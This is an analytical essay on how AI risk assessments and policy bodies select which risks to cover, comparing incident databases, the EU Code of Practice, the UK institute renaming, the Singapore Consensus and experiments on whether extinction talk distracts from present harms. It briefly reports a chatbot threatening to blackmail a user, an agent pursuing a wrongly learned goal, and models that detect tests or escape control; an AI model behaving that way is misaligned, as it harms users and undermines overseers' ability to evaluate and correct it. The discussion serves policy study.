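The AI Incident Database is a public archive of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. According to Stanford HAI, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD runs a separate monitor that uses software to collect news reports in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

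In a survey of businesses, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the proportion reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey did not cover China.

The rise in both databases is large enough that some of it is probably real, but it doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous per user. Far more people use AI than in 2022, and more journalists look for its failures. The editors of the AI Incident Database check each submission, which improves the records but delays their publication. The archive also over-represents English-language news and prominent cases.

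The AI Index illustrates its incident count with examples such as the chatbot Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 and the deepfake videos that scammers used to pose as the Chinese actor Jin Dong. Both cases had a date, identifiable victims and press coverage, so they were easy to record.

Unless loss of control has already happened, it can enter an incident database only through near misses. Power concentration hardly fits in one. The OECD defines an incident by its results, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or damage to property. A ministry might come to depend on one AI supplier over ten years without anything going wrong. The supplier's growing power would not count as an incident until it led to some other harm.

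### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive data, harm may occur before any protection is in place. The UN panel puts more weight on the second danger, warning that by the time governments have the evidence for a major decision, it may be too late to make it. The panel cites the February report when it describes the dilemma, so the two accounts are not independent findings.

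Bengio and colleagues also use the dilemma to justify concentrating on emerging risks, since they think it is most acute where scientists understand least. This reverses the usual rule by making limited evidence a reason to include a subject. But the same reasoning should have kept power concentration in the report, because researchers know much less about AI-assisted seizures of power than about AI-assisted cyberattacks, which have their own section.

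Others argue that an assessment shouldn't give speculative risks the same standing as measured ones. Algorithms have already wrongly denied people medical care, and officials can test whether a new rule helps. A forecast of catastrophe is much harder to disprove, since its supporters can always say that the systems aren't capable enough yet. If both subjects get sections of equal length under similar headings, a busy official may assume that the evidence for them is equally good. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues raised a related worry about the UN panel's emphasis.

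Some of the evidence on misalignment supports this caution. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The experiment shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal while appearing to have learned the right one, but many more steps would have to follow before humans lost control. Bengio and colleagues also mention a chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, and say it is unclear whether such behaviour foreshadows anything worse.

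Leaving out every unmeasured risk would be a mistake because governments have to make decisions about these risks anyway. If a report doesn't mention loss of control, some readers will treat its probability as zero, which is also a guess. Which risks have been measured depends partly on funding. Some risks, such as a coup, can't be tested in a trial, and the first good data on an irreversible harm could come from the disaster itself.

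The critics have a stronger case against the status given to speculative risks than against their inclusion. A report can include a speculative risk and state plainly what kind of evidence supports it. Bengio and colleagues do this in their introduction, where they separate risks with robust data from those that rest on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also commissioned forecasts and used four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which range from stagnation to rapid acceleration. Readers are unlikely to mistake these scenarios for measurements.

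The UN panel is less clear about the strength of its evidence. Its summary warns that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that concentrated AI "could enable authoritarian capture". "May" and "could" suggest similar confidence, although the first claim draws on a body of experiments and the second mostly on market shares. The panel could state its level of confidence in each main finding, as the IPCC does.

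### What the UN panel could not conclude

Near the end of its report, the UN panel lists seven areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions".

| Area | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether gains on single tasks add up to growth across an economy |
| Jobs | What overall effect AI will have on employment |
| Chemical and biological misuse | How far AI increases the danger from private groups |
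| Environment | The full cost in energy, water, minerals and waste, since no common reporting standard exists |
| Supply chain | The combined impact of mining, chip-making, data work and disposal |
| Governance | Whether existing rules and voluntary codes work in practice |
| People and societies | How individual use of AI adds up to changes in culture, politics and trust |

Neither loss of control nor power concentration is on the list. The panel says elsewhere that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, so it can't have left them out because it had the answers. It calls the seven areas examples, so the omission may mean little. Or the panel may have noticed gaps more easily where research already exists. Economists have published conflicting forecasts of productivity, which obviously can't all be right. No comparable set of estimates exists for the chance that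 an AI company captures a government.

The last row comes closest to gradual disempowerment. The panel says existing studies offer snapshots, such as chatbot usage or documented harms, but not the cumulative effect. A slow loss of human influence would be very hard to detect with such evidence.

Bengio and colleagues instead include a standard heading for missing evidence in their report's sections on risks. For loss of control, they say that researchers lack detailed accounts of how it would happen, agreed thresholds for when a model becomes too dangerous, and a reliable way to tell whether today's worrying behaviour will increase as models become more capable. The heading requires authors to state what they don't know, but only about risks that have a section. Power concentration has no section, so the report lists no gaps in the evidence about it.

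A list of gaps can also guide research funders' spending. Funders who followed the UN panel's list would pay for better job statistics and environmental reporting. Subjects with good data then tend to attract more funding.

### Counting frameworks

The MIT repository is the most thorough record of which AI risks people write about. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries, which Slattery and colleagues sorted into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. More than 75% of the frameworks cover AI system safety, and more than 75% cover social, economic and environmental harm. Only 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. The average framework covers eight of the 24 categories.

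The two high figures are weak evidence of how much attention misalignment and power concentration get. The system safety domain covers both misalignment and ordinary unreliability, so a framework that mentions only unreliable software counts towards the total. Power concentration shares its domain with job losses and carbon emissions, so a paper about data centres' electricity use would count towards that domain's total.

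Of the entries that Slattery and colleagues could classify, 62% concern harm after a company has released a system and 13% concern harm before release. The smaller group would include an executive misusing an unreleased model or an AI system escaping control during internal testing.

A count of frameworks measures how much attention a risk gets, not how dangerous it is, because each framework adds one to the total whether the risk it describes is minor or catastrophic. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are. Authors also borrow from one another. Of the 74 documents, Laura Weidinger is the first author of three and Bengio of two, from 2024 and 2025, which are almost certainly earlier editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. A new assessment that cited the repository to show that experts care about a risk would therefore partly be citing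 its own predecessors.

The selection rules also excluded documents in languages other than English and, in general, those about a single kind of risk. A long study of AI-enabled coups would therefore probably not count, while one line about power in a general list would. The number of entries is even less reliable than the number of frameworks because, as *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out, the repository lists the same concept separately for each framework that uses it. That paper also raises the question of whether frameworks lead to any actual measurement or stop at a catalogue, which is worth asking of all 74.

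The February 2026 safety report left concentrated power out of its headings, but experts asked directly about severity put it near the top. In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, participants rated the repository's 24 categories. MIT Sloan reports that they placed concentrated power among the five risks most likely to cause the most severe harm within five years. The other four were dangerous capabilities, competitive pressures, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information.

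These ratings are opinions, and the experts could rate only categories from earlier frameworks. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. That result needs careful reading because, as Slattery (2026) explains in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. By Lynch's figures, companies invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, so a bad year on the stock market might meet the financial threshold.

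### What would measure power concentration

Assessments that discuss power usually rely on figures collected for other purposes. The table lists the main figures from the UN panel and the AI Index.

| Proxy | Figure for 2025 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Location of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | United States 75%, China 15%, others 10% | Secret clusters, and who owns or controls each one |
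| Notable AI models by country | United States 59, China 35, others 13 | How capable each model is, and how many developers made them |
| Private companies' share of notable models | 91% | Whether three companies made them or fifty |
| Private investment in AI | United States $285.9 billion, China $12.4 billion | Money from governments |

The number of frontier developers, which the UN panel describes as "a handful", depends on how one defines the frontier, and there is no agreed test for which models qualify. Counting developers also gives the same weight to a company with a strong board as to one whose founder can overrule everybody.

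The proxies also give different pictures of the American lead over China, which looks large in private investment but small in model performance. American private investment was 23 times China's, but Lynch warns that this leaves out Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $912 billion into various industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. The United States had five times as much of the listed computing power as China but fewer than twice as many notable models. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%.

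The choice of unit can change the result even more than the choice of proxy. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's percentage share and adding the results, so a complete monopoly scores 10,000. If each country counts as one participant, the American and Chinese shares of computing power give 75² + 15², or 5,850. If each company counts instead, and five American companies each own a fifth of the American share while one Chinese company owns all of China's, the sum is six times 15², or 1,350. The score is more than three-quarters lower for the same computers. Counting by country is useful to a diplomat worried about dependence on Washington, while a competition regulator would count by company.

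The coup by an AI company's head and five colleagues would not show up in either proxy. If they took sole control of the company's best model, every figure in the table would be the same the next day, because these proxies measure only the resources someone might use to gain power, not whether anyone else could check that power.

A better measure would cover the checks in place. Inside a company, it could include how many people must approve a change to the most capable model, how far that model is ahead of anything the public can use, and whether outside auditors can search it for hidden loyalties. Most of this information would have to come from companies, so the rule against confidential data would exclude it unless a law required them to publish it.

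Other useful figures already exist or would be easy to collect. National statistics offices publish workers' share of income, which would probably fall if AI made people less necessary to the economy. It is an imperfect warning, because people might lose political influence before they lost wages. Governments could also find out how long each ministry could keep working if its AI supplier cut it off. They hold that information themselves, so assessors could ask for it without any company's permission.

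## Whether assessments change policy, and whether attention to one risk reduces attention to others

Around the turn of the century, researchers based at Harvard studied why governments act on some environmental assessments and ignore others. *Information as Influence*, by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, traced the difference to three judgements readers make. A report is salient if it bears on a decision the reader has to make, credible if the reader trusts the science, and legitimate if the reader thinks the process was fair to people in their position. These judgements differ between audiences, so one government can accept a report as legitimate while another rejects it.

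### One El Niño, two responses

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, by Cash, Clark and colleagues, draws on water management in the United States, international farm research, North Atlantic fisheries, and forecasts of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall in much of the world. The forecasts allow the clearest comparison because a single El Niño, in 1997 and 1998, threatened both regions where Cash and colleagues studied them.

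On several Pacific islands, forecasters discussed with local officials how a drought would affect the water supply. The island governments then set up drought task forces and began saving water before the dry months came. In Zimbabwe, subsistence farmers wanted to know when the rains would start in their own area, but the official forecast gave the chance of low total rainfall across a large region. Lenders responded to the forecast by cutting credit to farmers, and the drought turned out milder than many people had feared. The science was much the same in both places, but the islanders had more say in which questions the forecasters answered.

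This line of research draws on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on how scientists warn people about eruptions. Other researchers have since used the three criteria. For example, *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses them to study how a committee's design affects its advice.

The criteria are easier to apply once a government's response to a report is known. If the government acted on the report, a researcher can usually find an official who thought it relevant and fair, and if the government ignored it, someone will have complained about it. A stricter test would rate reports on all three qualities before anyone knew how governments would respond.

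The criteria can also conflict. A panel with more government nominees may seem more legitimate to those governments but less credible to scientists. Negotiators faced roughly this choice when deciding how to link governments to the UN panel on AI. The United States complained that the UN did not choose the panel's members transparently. That complaint is about legitimacy, so it would still apply even if every finding in the panel's report were correct.

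Clark and colleagues list framing and scope among the rules that determine whether an assessment has influence. Scope affects salience most directly, since an official in charge of discrimination law has little reason to open a report with no section on bias. If this is right, the choice of question affects who reads an assessment as well as what it covers.

The best evidence that an assessment influenced a decision about AI is an official text that names the assessment and explains how the drafters used it. A decision that comes after a report and resembles it is much weaker evidence, because the writers of both may have relied on an older source.

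### The EU's list of systemic risks

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the Code, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of their working groups. The Code's main list of risks changed between versions.

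| Version | Main list of systemic risks | Where discrimination stood |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Main list |
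| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | Optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | One of many examples for companies to consider |

The first change mostly reorganized the list. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the first draft listed automated AI research as a separate risk, and the drafters then merged it into loss of human oversight. Removing discrimination from the main list mattered more, because companies had to define an unacceptable level for each risk on that list.

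An assessment did have a documented part in the early drafts. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes the criteria for the list of risks. One criterion is that major international frameworks sufficiently recognise a risk. The draft gives four examples of such frameworks, including the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, from May 2024.

That criterion can't explain much of the selection, though, because the interim report also covered privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration, and none of them reached the main list. The drafters had two further practical criteria: a model's developer had to be able to assess the risk, and someone had to have already shown that such an assessment was possible. A company can test whether its model helps people make a virus, but it can't run a similar test on whether the company itself has become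 too powerful. Power concentration would probably have failed these criteria no matter how many assessments had discussed it.

The first full edition of the safety report, published in January 2025, had sections on bias and privacy. About six weeks later, the Code's drafters moved discrimination to the optional list. If the report had been guiding them, they would probably have given discrimination more weight.

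The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, criticized the change in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) and cited the report as evidence that the drafters had departed from an international consensus. The report treated privacy and environmental damage as systemic risks, whereas the third draft made privacy optional and, according to CDT, omitted the environment.

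The drafters gave two reasons of their own. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and the drafters read this as excluding risks that weaker models also pose. They also thought the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

CDT disputes both. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, so discrimination can grow with capability. As for other laws, most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished products, and a firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can do little about a bias in that model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These are good objections,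 but the drafters could reply that a code listing every serious risk would give companies less guidance on the ones no other law covers.

The European Commission attributes the third draft's improvements to feedback on the second, some of which conflicted. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the third draft, objected to the selected risks and asked for a focus on more immediate concerns. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) warned that developers could argue that they had never selected the optional risks, and so withhold information about them from businesses that build on their models.

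The final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) keeps the four main risks. It also has a longer list of examples that companies "will draw upon" when they look for other systemic risks, including discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power. The Code therefore covers power concentration only as a risk that a company has to raise about itself.

The Code's four risks closely resemble those in the 2026 safety report, which Bengio also chaired and which dropped bias and privacy as well. But the Code came out seven months earlier. It describes some systemic risks as ones that "may emerge at the frontier of model capabilities", and Bengio and colleagues define emerging risks in nearly the same way. The report may have followed the Code, or Bengio may have brought the same outlook to both. Both documents may also draw on the declaration governments made at Bletchley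 Park in 2023. The AI Act's definition predates the reports too, since the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim report appeared.

### A new name for the British institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. At its launch, the government promised work on risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025, under a Labour government, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

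The full safety report had appeared 16 days earlier. Institute staff had served in its secretariat, so the institute almost certainly knew that the report had a section on bias. If the government had taken its priorities from the report, it would have had no reason to single out bias for removal.

Politics is a more likely explanation. Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the American vice-president spoke at the Paris summit. Britain wanted good relations with the new administration in Washington, which regarded much of the work on bias and misinformation as censorship. In June the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Kyle never gave American pressure as a reason, so this is also an inference from timing.

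The renaming was a setback for people who worry about extinction, because the announcement stressed crime and national security and the new name dropped "safety", the word they had used for their own cause. Researchers who studied bias lost more, because bias left the institute's remit, while the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025.

The institute may have influenced the assessment. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias from the safety report a year after the institute stopped covering it, and the institute's staff were still helping to run the secretariat. But Bengio had the final say, and the published reasons for the narrower scope were different. Without minutes or correspondence connecting the two decisions, the timing could be a coincidence.

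### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) presented the results in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which explicitly builds on the *International AI Safety Report*. They took their definition of general-purpose AI from the report and credited it with inspiring their division of the field into risk assessment, development and control. They also drew on other lists of priorities, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the renamed British institute.

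This is the best-documented influence of the three cases. It was also the easiest to achieve, because the Consensus and the safety report shared contributors. Bengio sat on the eight-person committee that drafted the Consensus for consultation, and Sören Mindermann, one of its writing coordinators, worked on the safety report.

The safety report's influence was selective because Tegmark and colleagues covered technical research and excluded research on policy. They could use its material on testing and monitoring models, but not its discussion of market concentration. They included labour, misinformation and privacy as effects for researchers to measure.

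In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe this second edition of the consensus as a complement to the safety report. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and had contributors from 13 countries. The biggest change was that societal resilience, which means preparing institutions for AI failures and misuse, went from a subsection to a fourth main area. They attribute this to the growth in incidents, which they say had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The February 2026 safety report also had a section on resilience, but they don't give it as the reason for the change.

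The 2026 edition also translates the research agenda into policy areas, and near-term harms are prominent there. On child sexual abuse material, Casper and Mindermann consider the science fairly mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. On mental health, they recommend releasing systems gradually and measuring the effects on users, as in clinical trials. On loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model can detect them, and ways to check AI systems that oversee other AI systems.

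The 2026 agenda includes both child safety and loss of control. The 2026 edition also had more room for them, since its references begin on page 53, compared with page 33 in the 2025 edition, and it has a companion report on AI agents. No heading in either edition's table of contents names concentrated power.

The Consensus is meant to inform research funding, but it comes with no money to hand out. Grant records from before and after April 2025 could show whether funding changed, but the Consensus might not be the cause, since funders might have read the safety report directly, or the same companies' research plans.

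### A limited number of public problems

The Singapore writers could make room for a new subject by adding 20 pages, but a parliamentary committee has limited time. Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk based a theory of public problems on such limits in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), arguing that problems compete for attention in "public arenas", such as newspapers, legislatures, courts and charitable foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, which is the number of problems it can deal with at one time. A newspaper's capacity depends on column space, a committee's on hearing days and staff, and a foundation's on money. Individuals, too, can worry about only so much beyond their own lives.

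According to Hilgartner and Bosk, the number of problems a society recognises depends more on the capacity of its arenas than on how many harmful conditions exist. A problem is more likely to get attention in these arenas if it is dramatic or novel, or if it fits the prevailing culture and politics well. Attention in one arena also leads to attention in others. A hearing produces news stories, which give politicians a reason to hold another hearing, so a few problems can fill many arenas at once. People also compete over how to define each problem.

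The theory doesn't imply that AI risks compete mainly with each other for attention. Whether they do depends on whether the space for AI is fixed, or only the total space for all subjects. If an editor gives AI one page a week, a story about extinction pushes out a story about bias. But if the same story leads the editor to give AI two pages, coverage of bias may increase while some subject unrelated to AI loses space. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that concerns about AI generally reinforce one another in this way.

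Budgets are similarly ambiguous. Suppose a regulator employs ten people to test for bias and ten to test for loss of control, and then a minister, alarmed by a report, hires ten more to test for loss of control. The bias team still has ten people, but its share of the staff has fallen from a half to a third. Whether this looks like distraction depends on whether one measures the team's share or its size.

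### The distraction dispute

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms predates ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, reports the worry that stories about superintelligence, "while important", may draw attention away from pressing issues. In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

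One argument for this view is that few officials understand AI well, and a month they spend on a hypothetical superintelligence is a month they don't spend on a benefits system that is wrongly cutting people off. The people that system harms can testify, and engineers know how to fix its faults. Companies also have a financial interest in which risk gets attention, because promising to be careful with future models costs them little today, while liability for a biased hiring tool would cost them immediately. *Nature*'s editors added that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens arguments for regulation.

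The argument about company interests is weaker when fear of losing control of AI leads to binding duties. Under the EU Code, developers are expected to assess the risk of loss of control in models they already sell, which costs them money now. The limits on officials' time support the complaint about neglected present harms only if officials would otherwise have worked on those harms, rather than on unrelated issues such as tax reform.

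In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100.

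Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and Price suggests this as a crude standard for AI. In a world of eight billion people, a one in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, and a 1% chance amounts to 80 million. On this view, extinction deserves attention if its probability might not be extremely small. Critics who want to set it aside therefore have to rule out a larger probability, and Price doesn't think they have tried.

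This reasoning could seem to justify banning anything for which somebody can imagine a terrible outcome. Price answers that leading AI researchers think the probability of such an outcome from AI is far from tiny. A more serious limitation is that an official can use his principle to decide which risks to keep on the list, but not how much to spend on each. That also depends on whether the money would help. A million pounds might fix a biased algorithm but make no measurable difference to misalignment.

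People who worry about misalignment answer that preparation takes time. A government can order a company to correct a biased system after finding the bias, but if control over a powerful system fails, there may be no later chance to correct it, so the research has to come first. The strength of this argument depends on how soon such systems will arrive and whether today's research would still apply to them. Price himself sees no need to choose between the two kinds of risk, and thinks one community working on both would waste less money than two rival ones.

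The third complaint is that both groups neglect who holds power. Removing every bias from a facial recognition system could make it a better tool for a police state. If alignment were solved, the resulting AI would obey whoever owned it. In both cases the public has asked a company to improve its product but left the company in charge.

The texts that Oldenburg and Papyshev compare support this complaint more against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute than against the Distributed AI Research Institute. In their reading, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recognises that whoever controls a superintelligent AI would gain immense power, but only briefly, because the AI itself would end up in control, so the owner is a secondary concern. The institute's remedy is a coordinated international response that could halt AI development, and such a response would itself put a lot of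 power in a few hands. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants to redistribute power and resources to marginalised communities and to refuse some systems altogether. Its writers can't fairly be accused of ignoring who holds power, although they are more concerned with existing inequality than with a future coup.

### Experiments on the distraction hypothesis

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first complaint on members of the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and let nobody take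 part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups saw five headlines each, with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about immediate risks, and the third's were about benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

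Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Not every experiment included every question. The table shows how ratings changed among people who had read the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

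| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
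| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they made people think AI was more capable of causing those harms. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is surprising because existential risks include human extinction.

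One result does fit the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the adjusted p-value missed the threshold for significance by 0.001. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop. Its published figures imply that the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely, at least among Americans. The third experiment wasn't an exact repeat of the second, however. Half of the participants in the second were British, while the third had no British participants. Participants in the third also rated every statement, while those in the second rated one of each kind.

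The control group read nothing, so some of the effects could come from reading alarming news of any kind about AI. This matters most for the first experiment, where the rise in concern about immediate harms might have little to do with extinction.

Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. This is a fair summary of the paper and is more careful than its title.

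### Page limits, budgets and ministers' time

Participants in these experiments rated each risk separately, so they could rate extinction higher without rating bias lower, or even give every risk a ten. Hoes and Gilardi also asked other questions, including a ranking of risks and a petition for responsible AI, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the separate ratings. Ministers do have to divide their attention, because an hour spent with one adviser can't be spent with another.

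The participants also read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas officials can use an assessment for years and other people quote it in strategies and grant applications. A small effect could build up or disappear over that time. Even if voters worry about bias as much as ever, a committee may still cut the section on bias, as Bengio and colleagues did in 2026.

The decisions in London, Brussels and Singapore are closer to the competition between risks that critics describe, though they are few and were not randomised. Discrimination lost its place in the EU Code and in the British institute's remit while work on loss of control continued in both, which is the pattern the distraction hypothesis predicts. But the Code's drafters cited a legal definition and other laws, and the British government cited security. Neither said the change was needed to make room for extinction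 risk. In Singapore, the writers lengthened the document and gave mental health and child safety their own policy areas alongside loss of control.

A later study suggests that campaigners worried about extinction may gain more from discussing present harms than campaigners focused on present harms would gain from discussing extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their daily lives. They argue that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern, and report that tests of actual campaign messages supported this. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed. Their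 study is about public concern, however, and a message that fails to mobilise the public could still take up ministers' time.

An experiment with officials could test more directly whether attention to one risk reduces attention to others. Researchers could ask civil servants to read a summary of an assessment and then divide a fixed sum among several AI risks. Half of the copies, chosen at random, would include a chapter on loss of control. If the chapter raised spending on loss of control, spending on other risks would have to fall. The cut might fall on bias, or on a risk that neither version mentioned, such as power concentration.

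## Why early choices of question persist: chemical safety testing as an example

Officials divide up research budgets every year, and one year's choices affect the next. If an agency pays for tests on one kind of harm, it ends up with data about that harm and staff who know how to study it. The next committee choosing a question will then find the same question the easiest to fund and answer. A question could therefore stay in use after the people who chose it have left and their reasons no longer apply.

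Political scientists call this path dependence. Some use the term loosely, for any case in which earlier events affect later ones. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a narrower meaning, in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely because switching keeps getting harder. Economists say such a process has increasing returns.

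Much of the theory comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, whose 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* modelled people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. A technology that gets ahead by chance can pull further ahead until the market is locked into it. The winner isn't necessarily the best technology, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to displace it.

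Arthur attributed increasing returns to set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations, all of which could apply to research on a risk. A laboratory that already has the equipment to count tumours can run another cancer study more cheaply than it can start studying nerve damage. Its scientists get better at the work with practice. Regulators that use the same tests can share results. And a young toxicologist who expects agencies to keep paying for cancer research has a reason to specialise in it, which helps make the expectation come true.

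The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that harmful lock-in should be rare in markets, since investors who spot a better technology can profit by backing it. Pierson replied that this correction is much weaker in politics. Nobody can patent a better public institution, politicians seldom plan beyond the next few elections, and the designers of political institutions often deliberately make them hard to change.

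### An urn with four balls

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with an urn model named after the mathematician George Pólya. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. Pierson starts with one ball of each colour, which makes every final mix equally likely.

Suppose the urn starts with three balls for risk A and one for risk B, representing an agenda on which risk A has a head start. Each draw represents a funding decision, and the extra ball represents the data and expertise that the money produces.

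The chance of drawing A is 75% at first. If A comes up, the urn holds four A balls out of five and the chance rises to 80%. If B comes up, it falls to 60%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the average is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%. Each later draw also leaves the expected chance unchanged, so on average this urn preserves A's lead but doesn't enlarge it.

A single urn can still end up far from the average. After many draws, A's share settles at a value that follows a Beta(3,1) distribution. This distribution has a mean of 0.75, and the chance of ending below any share x is x³. A therefore has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of keeping more than half the urn, a 27% chance of ending up with more than nine-tenths, and a one in 64 chance of ending up with less than a quarter.

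Suppose someone who thinks B deserves more attention adds two B balls before the first draw. The urn then holds three of each, and B's expected share rises from 25% to 50%. If the same person waits until there are 75 A balls and 25 B balls, adding two raises B's share only to 27 out of 102, or about 26.5%. Raising it to 50% at that point would take 50 more B balls.

Luck also matters less by then. At the start, A's final share has a 95% chance of falling between 29% and 99%. Once the urn holds 75 and 25, that range narrows to about 66% to 83%.

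The model assumes that a risk's chance of funding equals its current share, that every decision counts equally, and that nobody removes balls or adds new colours. Real agendas break all of these assumptions. Balls are removed when programmes close or specialists retire, and new risks add new colours. A disaster can add the equivalent of 50 balls in a week. Returns can also diminish, because the tenth study of a chemical usually teaches scientists less than the first.

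Other changes to Pólya's urn model make lock-in stronger. If funders favour the leading topic by more than its existing share would justify, one topic can take over almost completely. Pierson suspects that many real processes are closer to this version, which has two possible outcomes, than to Pólya's, where the shares can settle almost anywhere.

The urn model's most important omission is how much harm A and B do. If A does three times as much harm as B, a steady 75% share for A might be about right, and its persistence would not be a problem. The model can show how an early choice could last, but we need a real case to find out whether one did and whether it mattered.

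### From the Delaney clause to the Red Book

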